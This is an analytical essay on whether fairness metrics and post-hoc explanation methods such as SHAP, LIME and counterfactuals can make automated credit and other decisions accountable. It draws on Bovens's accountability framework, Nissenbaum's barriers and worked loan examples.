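# Can fairness metrics and explanation methods make automated decisions accountable?

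## Automated decisions and the tools used to examine them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public bodies to allocate welfare and housing. The software is often a statistical model, a program that uses patterns from past cases to predict something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay. People usually remain involved in the process. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 55% of AI uses in the sector involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

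Researchers have developed two kinds of tools for examining these systems: methods that explain a decision, and metrics that compare how groups of people fare. Both are now used to hold organisations to account. Each tool's contribution depends on where in the process it applies. A single loan application illustrates the parts of that process.

### One loan application

A woman applies to a bank for a personal loan, and the bank pulls her credit record. The record usually shows whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she is using, what kinds of accounts she has held and for how long, and how many she has recently opened or applied for. This list comes from *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drafted in discussion with four large banks.

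These data go into a model that the bank or a vendor has trained on the records of earlier borrowers. The quantity the model predicts, called its target, is default within a set period. Older credit models give each input a more or less fixed weight. Machine learning models search automatically through combinations of inputs and can find intricate patterns. For example, a recent missed payment may count for less on a card the applicant rarely uses than on one she uses every week, and moderate use of credit may signal lower risk than either heavy use or almost none. In US bank lending, the trained model stays fixed until its developers update it.

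The output is a score. Our applicant gets 640 on the 300 to 850 scale used by FICO and VantageScore, the two best-known American credit scores. That number ranks her against other borrowers, but her chance of default at that score changes with the economy.

The bank sets thresholds to turn scores into decisions. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further at those in between. With a score of 640, this applicant would have her application reviewed by a member of staff, whereas a bank with an upper threshold of 630 would approve her without that review. Lenders may also apply rules outside the model. Some refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, whatever their score. For approved applicants, the score can also determine the interest rate. FinRegLab gives the hypothetical example of a mortgage at 6% for a borrower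 with a score of 760 and at 6.7% for one with 660.

The staff member's response is the least predictable step. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes the ideal as a loan officer who reads the model's recommendation, weighs circumstances such as a recent change of job, and approves or overrides it. Much of the evidence on real reviewers comes from outside banking and is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computed risk scores, cites one study in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time and others in which they often overrode it. Frequent overrides do not show that reviewers are overriding the right recommendations. In work by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who approves nearly everything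 becomes what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a "crumple zone", someone positioned to absorb the blame for a decision that the software effectively made. California's new rules count a human as involved only if that person can interpret the output, actually analyses it and has the authority to change the result, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend the chain of steps at both ends. Theirs starts before any data come in, when somebody decides that the organisation needs the system, what it is for and whom to buy it from. It continues after the decision, to the consequences for the applicant and any investigation. They argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in a careless assumption about its use, and that inspecting the model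 alone will miss them.

### What each party can see

Five parties have a stake in the decision, and they see very different amounts of it.

The vendor builds and supplies the system, and knows its training data, design and test results. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system to make decisions. It sees the inputs and outputs, sets the thresholds, and later learns which borrowers repaid. If the bank built the model, it can also examine how the model works inside. If it bought the model, it depends on the vendor for that information. FinRegLab reports that vendors vary widely in what they disclose. Some routinely provide detailed reports on a model's structure and testing, while others cite competition and intellectual property concerns and disclose much less. The bank remains answerable to its examiners either way.

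Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that UK financial firms rated most important, according to a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. The figures are rough because only about 100 firms completed the survey and they reported on themselves, but firms have little reason to understate how well they understand their systems.

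The decision subject, the person the deployer makes a decision about, usually sees the least. She may not know that software played any part. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study in which 62% of Facebook users did not know that the site curated their feeds, along with reports of hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding applicants for their vacancies. A refused borrower in the United States learns more than most, because the lender must send her the principal reasons, normally no more than four or five, but it need not tell her how or why those factors mattered. Elsewhere, even a direct request may fail. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who asked how a system had calculated rental subsidies and got nothing, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it.

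An auditor evaluates the system, and may be the deployer's employee, its contractor or an outsider. How much access the auditor has to the system makes a great difference. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes methods that range from reading the code to sending in real or simulated users and recording how the system treats them. The second approach comes from older discrimination tests, in which two people who differed in only one respect, such as ethnicity, approached the same landlord.

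The regulator can usually demand more information than any outsider. A bank examiner may ask how the bank tested a model, on what data, and whether the relationships it relies on make economic sense. But banks are supervised more closely than most organisations that use automated decisions, so the loan is a favourable case in this respect.

Cobbe and colleagues list secrecy as one obstacle to examining automated decisions, along with technical illiteracy, the mismatch between a model's mathematics and ordinary human reasoning, and the less obvious problem of "unwitting opacity", where nobody thought to keep the relevant records. Even a regulator with full legal powers cannot inspect records that nobody kept.

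### Counting right and wrong decisions

Most measurements of such a system start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. The counts below are invented. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the bank drops the middle band and refuses everyone under a single cut-off. As in a medical test, a "positive" is the unfavorable result, here a person the model flags as likely to default.

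| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 140 true positives | 100 false positives | 240 |
| Not flagged and approved | 60 false negatives | 700 true negatives | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 140 true positives are people the model correctly flagged, and the 700 true negatives are people it correctly passed. The 100 false positives would have repaid a loan but didn't get one. The 60 false negatives got a loan and will default on it. The base rate, the share of the group that actually has the predicted property, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

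The model is right about 840 of the 1,000 applicants, but a bank that approved everybody without a model would be right about 800. The accuracy figure also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Of the 240 people the bank refused, 100 would have repaid the loan. With the same model, the bank can reduce that number by lowering its cut-off, but it will then lend to more of the 200 people who default. Raising the cut-off has the opposite effect.

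The bank can observe repayment only among borrowers it approved. It made no loans to the people in the top row, so any figure for false positives in lending is partly an estimate.

### Explanations and fairness metrics

An explanation is an account of why a particular case came out as it did, though some methods instead describe a model's overall behaviour. A deployer can get one in two ways. The first is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read how it reaches its output. An example is a short scorecard that subtracts a set number of points for each late payment. FinRegLab describes lenders who pursue this by limiting the inputs and structure of a machine learning model, and cautions that the result can still involve complex mathematics. The second is to keep a more complicated model and apply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes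 afterwards without altering the model. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the result, and might attribute most of our applicant's shortfall to her heavy use of existing credit. Another, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to differ for the result to change. For example, if her card balances had been halved, she would have scored 705 and got the loan.

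A readable model serves as its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation about the model and can be wrong. Some lenders used to train a simple model to imitate their complicated one and then explain the simple model, but FinRegLab reports wide agreement today that this is too inaccurate for telling applicants why they were refused. Newer methods have largely replaced it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI also used some explanation method. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most explanations went to the organisation's own engineers, who used them as "sanity checks" on the model.

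A fairness metric compares a model's outputs or errors between groups to check whether the system treats one group worse than another. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are women and half are men, and that 400 people in each half would repay. If 70 of the 100 false positives are women and 30 are men, the bank has wrongly refused 17.5% of the creditworthy women and 7.5% of the creditworthy men. The original table does not show this difference. Other metrics compare the share of each group that gets a loan, or how often approved borrowers in each group default, and the choice of metric matters a great deal. An auditor can calculate many of these metrics from only the outcomes and a record of who belongs to which group, without inspecting the model itself.

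Neither tool can replace the other. Each of those 70 women could receive a fully accurate explanation of her own score and still not know about the gap. The metric would reveal the gap, but none of the women would learn from it why the bank turned her down.

### How the tools became instruments of accountability

Engineers use fairness metrics and explanation methods mainly to find faults. The tools' public role grew out of disputes in the 2010s over scores that people could neither inspect nor effectively challenge. Amazon reportedly shut down a recruiting system that discriminated against women. Regulators investigated the Apple Card after complaints that it gave men higher credit limits. In the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, the court ruled that a defendant's right to due process was not breached when he received no explanation for his criminal risk score. Two complaints recur in these cases,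 that people cannot find out why the system judged them as it did and that people like them seem to fare worse. Explanation methods appear to address the first complaint, and fairness metrics the second.

Computer scientists and social scientists took up both grievances together. According to Columbia University's *FATES Elaborated*, they held yearly workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning from 2014. The group's *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* lists explainability and fairness alongside accuracy and auditability. The document, which is in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, opens by tying accountability to an obligation to "report, explain, or justify" decisions and rejecting "the algorithm did it" as an excuse.

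Legislators have also taken up explanations and audits. American lenders have had to tell refused applicants the reasons since the 1970s. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation started a long debate over whether it included a right to an explanation. New York City began to require bias audits of hiring software, and new duties to notify and inform people subject to automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. An organization that uses automated decisions can now meet part of its legal obligations by producing an explanation or a table of metrics.

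Some disputes don't fit this pattern well. In 2020, students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favored richer schools. They protested because they knew how it worked, and they wanted someone to defend the method or withdraw it. If a deployer does everything the tools allow, giving each person an accurate explanation and publishing measurements of how every group fares, has anyone made it answer for its decisions?

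## What accountability requires

The most influential definition of accountability in writing on automated decisions comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European Union governance. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a general term of praise, close in meaning to good government. He wanted a narrower definition that would let an observer establish whether a given organisation is accountable.

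### Bovens's definition

In this narrow sense, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, such as the bank that refused a loan. The forum is the specific person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as a court, regulator, parliament or journalist, so a statement to the world in general does not qualify.

The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The obligation can be formal, as when a law requires a bank to report to its supervisor, or informal, as with a press conference after a scandal. The forum must be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and then pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

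Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates answering to someone from merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The consequences he means range from fines to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

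A bank usually faces several forums at once. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that they want different information and judge by different criteria. A bank supervisor may be satisfied that a credit model predicts losses well, while a court hearing a discrimination claim wants to know whom the bank refused. Bovens is least sure about social forums, such as interest groups and customer panels, because they often lack the power to judge or penalise.

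The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, keeps these elements but treats accountability as a social practice, which can be well established or only beginning. She does so because Bovens describes arrangements in which both sides already accept that the actor owes an account. Suppose residents demand to know what chemicals a factory releases into their water, and the company replies that no law obliges it to tell them. It seems wrong to conclude that the company is simply not accountable. Johnson sees the beginning of an accountability practice, and thinks the demand itself helps create the obligation. Even an evasive reply can help, because a company that responds to accusations of pollution with a report on its charitable work concedes that the public may ask for an account. But her examples also support a less hopeful reading, since a company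 that can satisfy the public with such reports may never have to discuss the pollution.

Johnson's more important addition is that accountability depends on norms. After a bridge collapses, investigators may trace the failure to one beam and then ask whether the manufacturer made it to standard, whether the designers specified the right dimensions and whether the contractor installed it properly. Each question relies on an existing norm and points to a party who should have met it. In 2022, she found few comparable norms for choosing training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough to use. She also excludes the software itself from the list of actors because, unlike the people and organisations that design and use it, it cannot have obligations or face consequences.

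### Four ideas close to accountability

Transparency means that people can see how something works, but they may still miss its flaws. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adapted from remarks danah boyd prepared for a 2016 roundtable at the European Parliament, gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. The code was public and thousands of experts worked with it, yet the flaw went unnoticed from 2011 to 2014. Disclosure can also obstruct scrutiny. Cobbe and colleagues describe "strategic opacity", in which an organisation releases so much material, or presents it so awkwardly, that nobody can find what matters.

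Responsibility concerns who brought something about or had a duty to prevent it. Suppose a data analyst at a bank mislabels a column, and the bank's lending model then rejects hundreds of reliable borrowers. The analyst is responsible for the error, but the regulator will call on a senior executive who never touched the data to explain it.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from accountability, which requires a party to answer for its actions. The same party often has both duties, but under strict liability a company that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every care, and it does not have to justify its actions.

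A system is auditable if somebody could examine it. Cobbe and colleagues propose keeping records at every stage of the process so a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. A bank with perfect records that nobody requests is auditable, but it has not had to answer to anyone. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that even a completed audit only produces information, which forums must then work to understand and use.

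### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Bovens's definition includes a duty to explain and a duty to justify, and an organisation can meet one without meeting the other. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows the legal scholar Malgieri in distinguishing an explanation, which gives the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which shows that the decision was right and just.

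A bank may accurately explain that it refused a woman mainly because she was using 85% of her available credit. To justify the refusal, it would also have to show that heavy credit use predicts default among people like her, that the law allows it to use this fact, and that its cut-off is reasonable. In the invented figures given earlier, the bank would have to defend turning away 100 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 140 who would have defaulted. It cannot do that by describing how the model weighed her data, because managers chose the cut-off outside the model.

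A justification can also fail to explain. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, a justification says why a decision is good but may not describe how anyone reached it. A bank could therefore defend a refusal with good reasons that played no part in the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* avoids this problem by treating the explanation as one part of the justification. That is the better rule for a forum, which needs to know that the bank acted on the reasons it defends.

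The same paper also quotes the legal theorist Schauer, who observed that a person who gives a reason normally invokes a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If using 85% of her credit is a good reason to refuse this woman, it should be a good reason to refuse others in her position, and a forum can check whether the bank refused them too.

Some European regulators now ask for justification as well. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board under which an organisation should state why the categories of data it uses are pertinent and why a person's profile is relevant to the decision. According to the paper, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of the decision itself when it involves automated processing.

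### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. She named four barriers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Twenty-five years later, Cooper, Nissenbaum and others reconsidered these barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that no one is clearly to blame. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group frames the problem and gathers data, another trains dozens of candidate models and selects the best by some measure, and a third monitors the model in use. Any of these groups may have built on another company's general-purpose model. Bovens describes a partial remedy in which the organisation itself is held to account without first identifying the individual at fault. This works well for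 a bank that built its own model, but if the bank bought the model, it and the vendor can still blame each other.

Nissenbaum complained that programmers presented bugs as natural hazards, for which nobody could be at fault. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because some errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can dismiss every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic, and a model that achieves it in testing has usually just memorised its data. But people decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable, and they can be asked to justify that decision.

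Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues think even the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" encourages this mistake, because it treats software as the accountable party. They add that people can also use mathematics as a scapegoat. When journalists found racial bias in a criminal risk score, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to a measure on which its product showed no bias.

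Explanations may make this problem worse. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that appears to give reasons looks more like an agent whom people can blame, which draws attention away from its developers. An explanation may also shift blame to the person the decision is about. A woman who learns that she would have got the loan with a lower card balance may seem to have had control over the result, even if she could not afford to pay the balance down. The evidence for the first claim is partly indirect. In one study they cite, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but this holds whether or not the systems provide explanations.

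Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Nissenbaum was referring to the licence terms that customers accept by opening the box. Cooper and colleagues add vendors who cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask for access, and manufacturers who blame the user, as Tesla has after accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

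These barriers can weaken. Cooper and colleagues observe that researchers measured disparities in outputs and came to expect developers to correct them, although computer scientists could have treated discriminatory outputs as just another bug or as an inherent feature of machine learning. This counts in favour of fairness metrics, because a disparity is harder to call an accident once people routinely measure it.

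### Two invented lenders

Two hypothetical lenders each have only part of what Bovens describes. One publishes its entire model, including the thresholds, but no regulator supervises it, no court will hear a complaint, and it never replies to letters. The other reveals nothing about its model, but the law requires it to compensate every applicant it wrongfully refuses.

| Element | Open lender | Sealed lender |
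|---|---|---|
| A particular forum | None | The court that hears claims |
| Obligation to give an account | None; it publishes by choice | None; it only has to pay |
| Explanation | Complete | None |
| Justification | None | None |
| Questions | Anyone may ask, but it need not reply | Only whether a refusal was wrongful |
| Judgement | Readers' opinions | A ruling on each claim |
| Consequences | Bad publicity at most | Compensation |

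Strictly speaking, neither lender is accountable, but the sealed lender comes closer because a forum can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) sets three conditions for accountability: the actor recognises an authority, the authority can interrogate the actor, and the actor's power is limited. The sealed lender meets the first and third but largely escapes interrogation, while the open lender meets none of the three.

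People who prefer the open lender may have a different idea of accountability in mind. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call the organisation to account. The open lender does well on the first because openness is admirable. People's preferences also depend on what they want accountability to achieve. For Johnson, it exists to constrain power, and compensation constrains a lender more than publication does. But someone who believes that refused applicants deserve to know the reasons, whatever happens next, will find the sealed lender's compensation a poor substitute for an explanation.

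Compensation may also change very little, because a lender that keeps its model sealed can pay and carry on as before if that costs less than improving the model. Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic about strict liability, which they think gives those best placed to prevent harm a reason to take great care. *Just Strict Liability* defends it on moral grounds, arguing that a business wrongs people when it hands over its dealings with them to a machine incapable of care, even if the machine is efficient and seldom errs. On this view, the business pays to acknowledge a wrong as well as to cover a loss.

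In practice, compensation also depends on the kind of information that the sealed lender withholds. Someone has to decide which refusals were wrongful, and a refused applicant has no repayment record to use as evidence. If she has to prove her case without seeing the lender's data, she will nearly always lose. If the lender has to prove that it was right to refuse her, it must open its records.

### The argument for the tools

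This dependence on information is where the case for explanation methods and fairness metrics begins. Put as an argument, the case is that these tools make a deployer accountable for its automated decisions, provided that four premises hold:

1. The tools give accurate and relevant information about the decisions.
2. The standard applied is one that the decision-maker did not simply choose for itself.
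3. The party under evaluation does not control the evaluation.
4. The findings reach someone able to overturn decisions, repair the harm and penalise the decision-maker.

The open lender supplies plenty of accurate information and still answers to nobody, so such information is not enough for accountability. Later sections test each premise in turn.

Defenders of the tools can reply that a forum needs information before it can judge anything. In the earlier example, no applicant knows that she has a complaint, and no court can hear one, until someone calculates the gap between women and men. Bovens says that transparency is not accountability, but he still calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability.

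Publication may also have some effect before any forum acts. Bovens notes that school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents used the reports to complain or to move their children, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for their results in public. The example is encouraging, but those reports came from independent inspectors, and a bank may do its own testing.

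*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) offers the most ambitious technical version of the defence. Kroll and colleagues doubt that publishing source code achieves much. Most people cannot read it, and in machine learning the code shows how the model was trained but not the rule it learned. Publishing a rule also does not prove that the organisation used it in a particular case. Their example is the annual lottery for US diversity visas. Even if the code were public, an official could rerun the random draw until a favoured applicant won, and a computer can produce thousands of draws in minutes.

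They propose designing systems from the start so that the operator can prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that it applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case. This has four parts:

- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who the decision subjects would be.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
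- No interested party can control any random inputs.

The operator can use cryptographic methods to prove much of this to an outsider without revealing the rule. A refused applicant would then know that the bank had not made up a rule just for her, which neither a published model nor an ordinary explanation can establish.

An organisation could pass every one of these checks while applying a bad rule to everyone, such as a lender that refuses all applicants from a poor district. Proof of uniform treatment would not have satisfied the students who protested against England's exam algorithm in 2020. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a practice is good policy. They extend their methods to some questions of substance, such as proving that a credit model did not use race as an input. But that proof would not help the residents of the poor district,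 because the lender could refuse them all by postcode without recording anyone's race.

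## What an explanation of a decision can show

Explanations can help hold a lender to account only if they give accurate and relevant information about its decisions. An explanation can be calculated correctly and still leave out what the applicant or a court needs to know, even when the decision rule is very simple.

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan only if the applicant has both a low income and a short time in her job, and it refuses an applicant who meets both conditions. The rule isn't hidden and anyone can understand it, yet the standard explanation methods give different answers about how much her income and her job tenure each contributed to the refusal.

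### Shapley values

Many feature attributions rely on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount that member adds to the earnings on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. To explain a model, researchers treat its features (the inputs) as the team members and its output as the earnings. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, works this way.

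The formula, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, present it, is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are "present". The final bracket is how much adding feature *i* to *S* changes the output, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

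A model cannot run with an input missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of an absent feature. A common choice is the value of a reference person. The table shows the model's output for our applicant using two reference people, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

| Features taken from the applicant | Reference: high income, long tenure | Reference: low income, long tenure |
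|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 0 |
| Tenure only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the high earner as the reference, the first feature to join adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so income and tenure get 1/2 each. With the low earner as the reference, tenure adds 1 in either order and income adds nothing, so tenure gets 1 and income gets 0.

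Both calculations are correct. The applicant differs in both income and tenure from a high earner who has kept the same job for years, but only in tenure from a low earner who has done the same.

Lenders can also compare her with a whole group. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that the attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against its members. Suppose that half of all applicants have neither problem, 30% have only a low income, 10% have only a short tenure and 10% have both. Her income then gets an attribution of 0.35 and her tenure 0.55. The rule treats the two features identically, but tenure gets more because short tenure is rarer than low income among these applicants.

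The two figures add up to 0.9, the gap between her output of 1 and the group's average of 0.1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that Shapley values explain why an output differs from the average, and that there may be no real case with the average output. In this example, each applicant is either refused (1) or not (0), so nobody has an output of 0.1. The choice of group also matters with real credit data. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares one borrower with all applicants, with those who defaulted and with those who repaid, and reports different attributions each time.

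Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that only the Shapley formula meets four conditions: a feature that never changes the result gets zero, interchangeable features get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible definitions make the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one attribution.

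Merrick and Taly demonstrate this with an invented moving company. One of its models recommends all men and no women. Another recommends only men who are good at lifting, which is the same kind of "and" rule as in the loan example. They use four methods based on Shapley values to explain why each model recommended a man who lifts well.

| Credit given to | SHAP, as originally defined | KernelSHAP | QII | IME |
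|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, in the men-only model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lifting, in the men-only model | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex, in the model that uses both | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Lifting, in the model that uses both | 0.472 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

SHAP's figures for the men-only model would be a serious problem in a discrimination case. The model ignores lifting, but SHAP in its original form gives lifting as much credit as sex. It fills in absent features from people who share the features that are present, and in this invented pool every good lifter is a man, so knowing that a candidate lifts well reveals his sex. The other methods break that link and correctly give lifting no credit for the men-only model, but they still disagree about the model that uses both features.

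These examples are small enough to calculate exactly. The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but only for one definition of *v*. For most other models, analysts rely on sampling, which adds random error to the ambiguity.

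### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates how the model treats cases similar to one applicant's. The software creates many altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, usually giving more influence to the versions closest to the original. The formula's weights are the explanation.

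With two yes-or-no features, there are only four versions of our applicant. If all four have equal influence, the best-fitting formula gives income and tenure a weight of 1/2 each. If each changed feature cuts a version's influence to a quarter, both weights rise to 0.8. The formula is also an approximation. With equal influence, it gives our applicant 0.75 and a person with neither problem −0.25, while the model gives them 1 and 0. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists the width of the neighbourhood and the number of altered versions among the settings that change a LIME explanation.

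A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, without dividing up the blame for it. In this case the software finds two such changes. The lender would have approved the applicant if she had had either a higher income or more time in her job. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by making each change and running the model again.

Each counterfactual changes one feature, so they are equally close if we only count changes. Suppose the applicant needs either another £3,000 a year or another eight months in her job. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds of income somebody decides to treat as equal to a month of tenure. That choice matters to her because a lender that reports only the tenure leaves her to wait eight months when a pay rise next week would have been enough.

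The number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of features. Bordt and colleagues used the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The lender could report all of them, but an applicant would find the full list almost as hard to use as the model itself.

### When the two sides have opposing interests

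Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. When a company builds a tool to help doctors recognise skin cancer, both sides want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan has different interests from the applicant, especially if she suspects discrimination. They argue that post-hoc explanations, useful as they are in cooperative settings, fail in adversarial ones. Their argument has four premises:

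1. In an adversarial setting, whoever provides the explanation benefits from one that the recipient cannot contest.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that could serve as a standard for judging explanations.
3. The provider can choose among many plausible explanations, because it selects the method, the settings, the model and the reference data.
4. An outsider with enough access to check an explanation could test the model directly instead.

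The premise about incentives fits a disputed refusal well, but a lender's interests don't always conflict with the applicant's. A lender earns money from people who repay, so it has some reason to tell an applicant who was nearly approved accurately what would change the result. Bordt and colleagues observe that people have a reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, whereas a loan refusal may be a single exchange. Researchers have shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading. But the argument doesn't depend on dishonesty, because a lender that keeps the software's default settings still determines which explanation the applicant gets.

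The claim that no true reason exists is more contentious. In the loan example, the refusal has a complete and true explanation, that her income was low and her tenure was short. But there is no uniquely correct way to divide the blame between the two. This ambiguity comes from reducing a joint cause to separate shares, not from secrecy or complexity, which this rule lacks.

A complete account of a model with hundreds of interacting inputs is too long for anyone to read, so any usable explanation must leave things out. Bordt and colleagues are right that mathematics alone cannot determine what to omit. They compare the problem to sorting data into clusters, where several groupings may be reasonable and no single one is correct. But an explanation can still be wrong. If the model never uses an applicant's postcode, a statement that her postcode led to the refusal is false. Bordt and colleagues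 accept that tests can rule out methods whose explanations don't change when the model does.

To show how much freedom the provider has in choosing an explanation, Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person and one model, which predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. They also published results for the first few people in their test data, and in many cases the methods agreed on some features and differed on others. The methods measure different things, so their results need not match, but Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider may present any of them as "the" explanation.

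An explanation also depends on the choice of model. Researchers trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a dataset of diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured such disagreements more systematically. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

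They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants and their scores from COMPAS, a US criminal risk tool. For a neural network trained on those data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, which means that features ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, and some pairs of methods consistently matched on the COMPAS data.

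In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who use these tools pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a later attempt to remove the conflict by training a model so that different methods explain it in similar ways. This could make a lender's explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both omit what an applicant needs to know.

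The last premise, that anyone able to check an explanation does not need it, holds better for an examiner than for a refused applicant. To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to submit invented applicants to the model and see the results. Bordt and colleagues note that she could then compare how the model treats different groups, without relying on an explanation the bank chose. A refused applicant has no such access, and a comparison of groups would not tell her what to change. An explanation can still help the examiner, because it commits the bank to a reason she can check against its other decisions.

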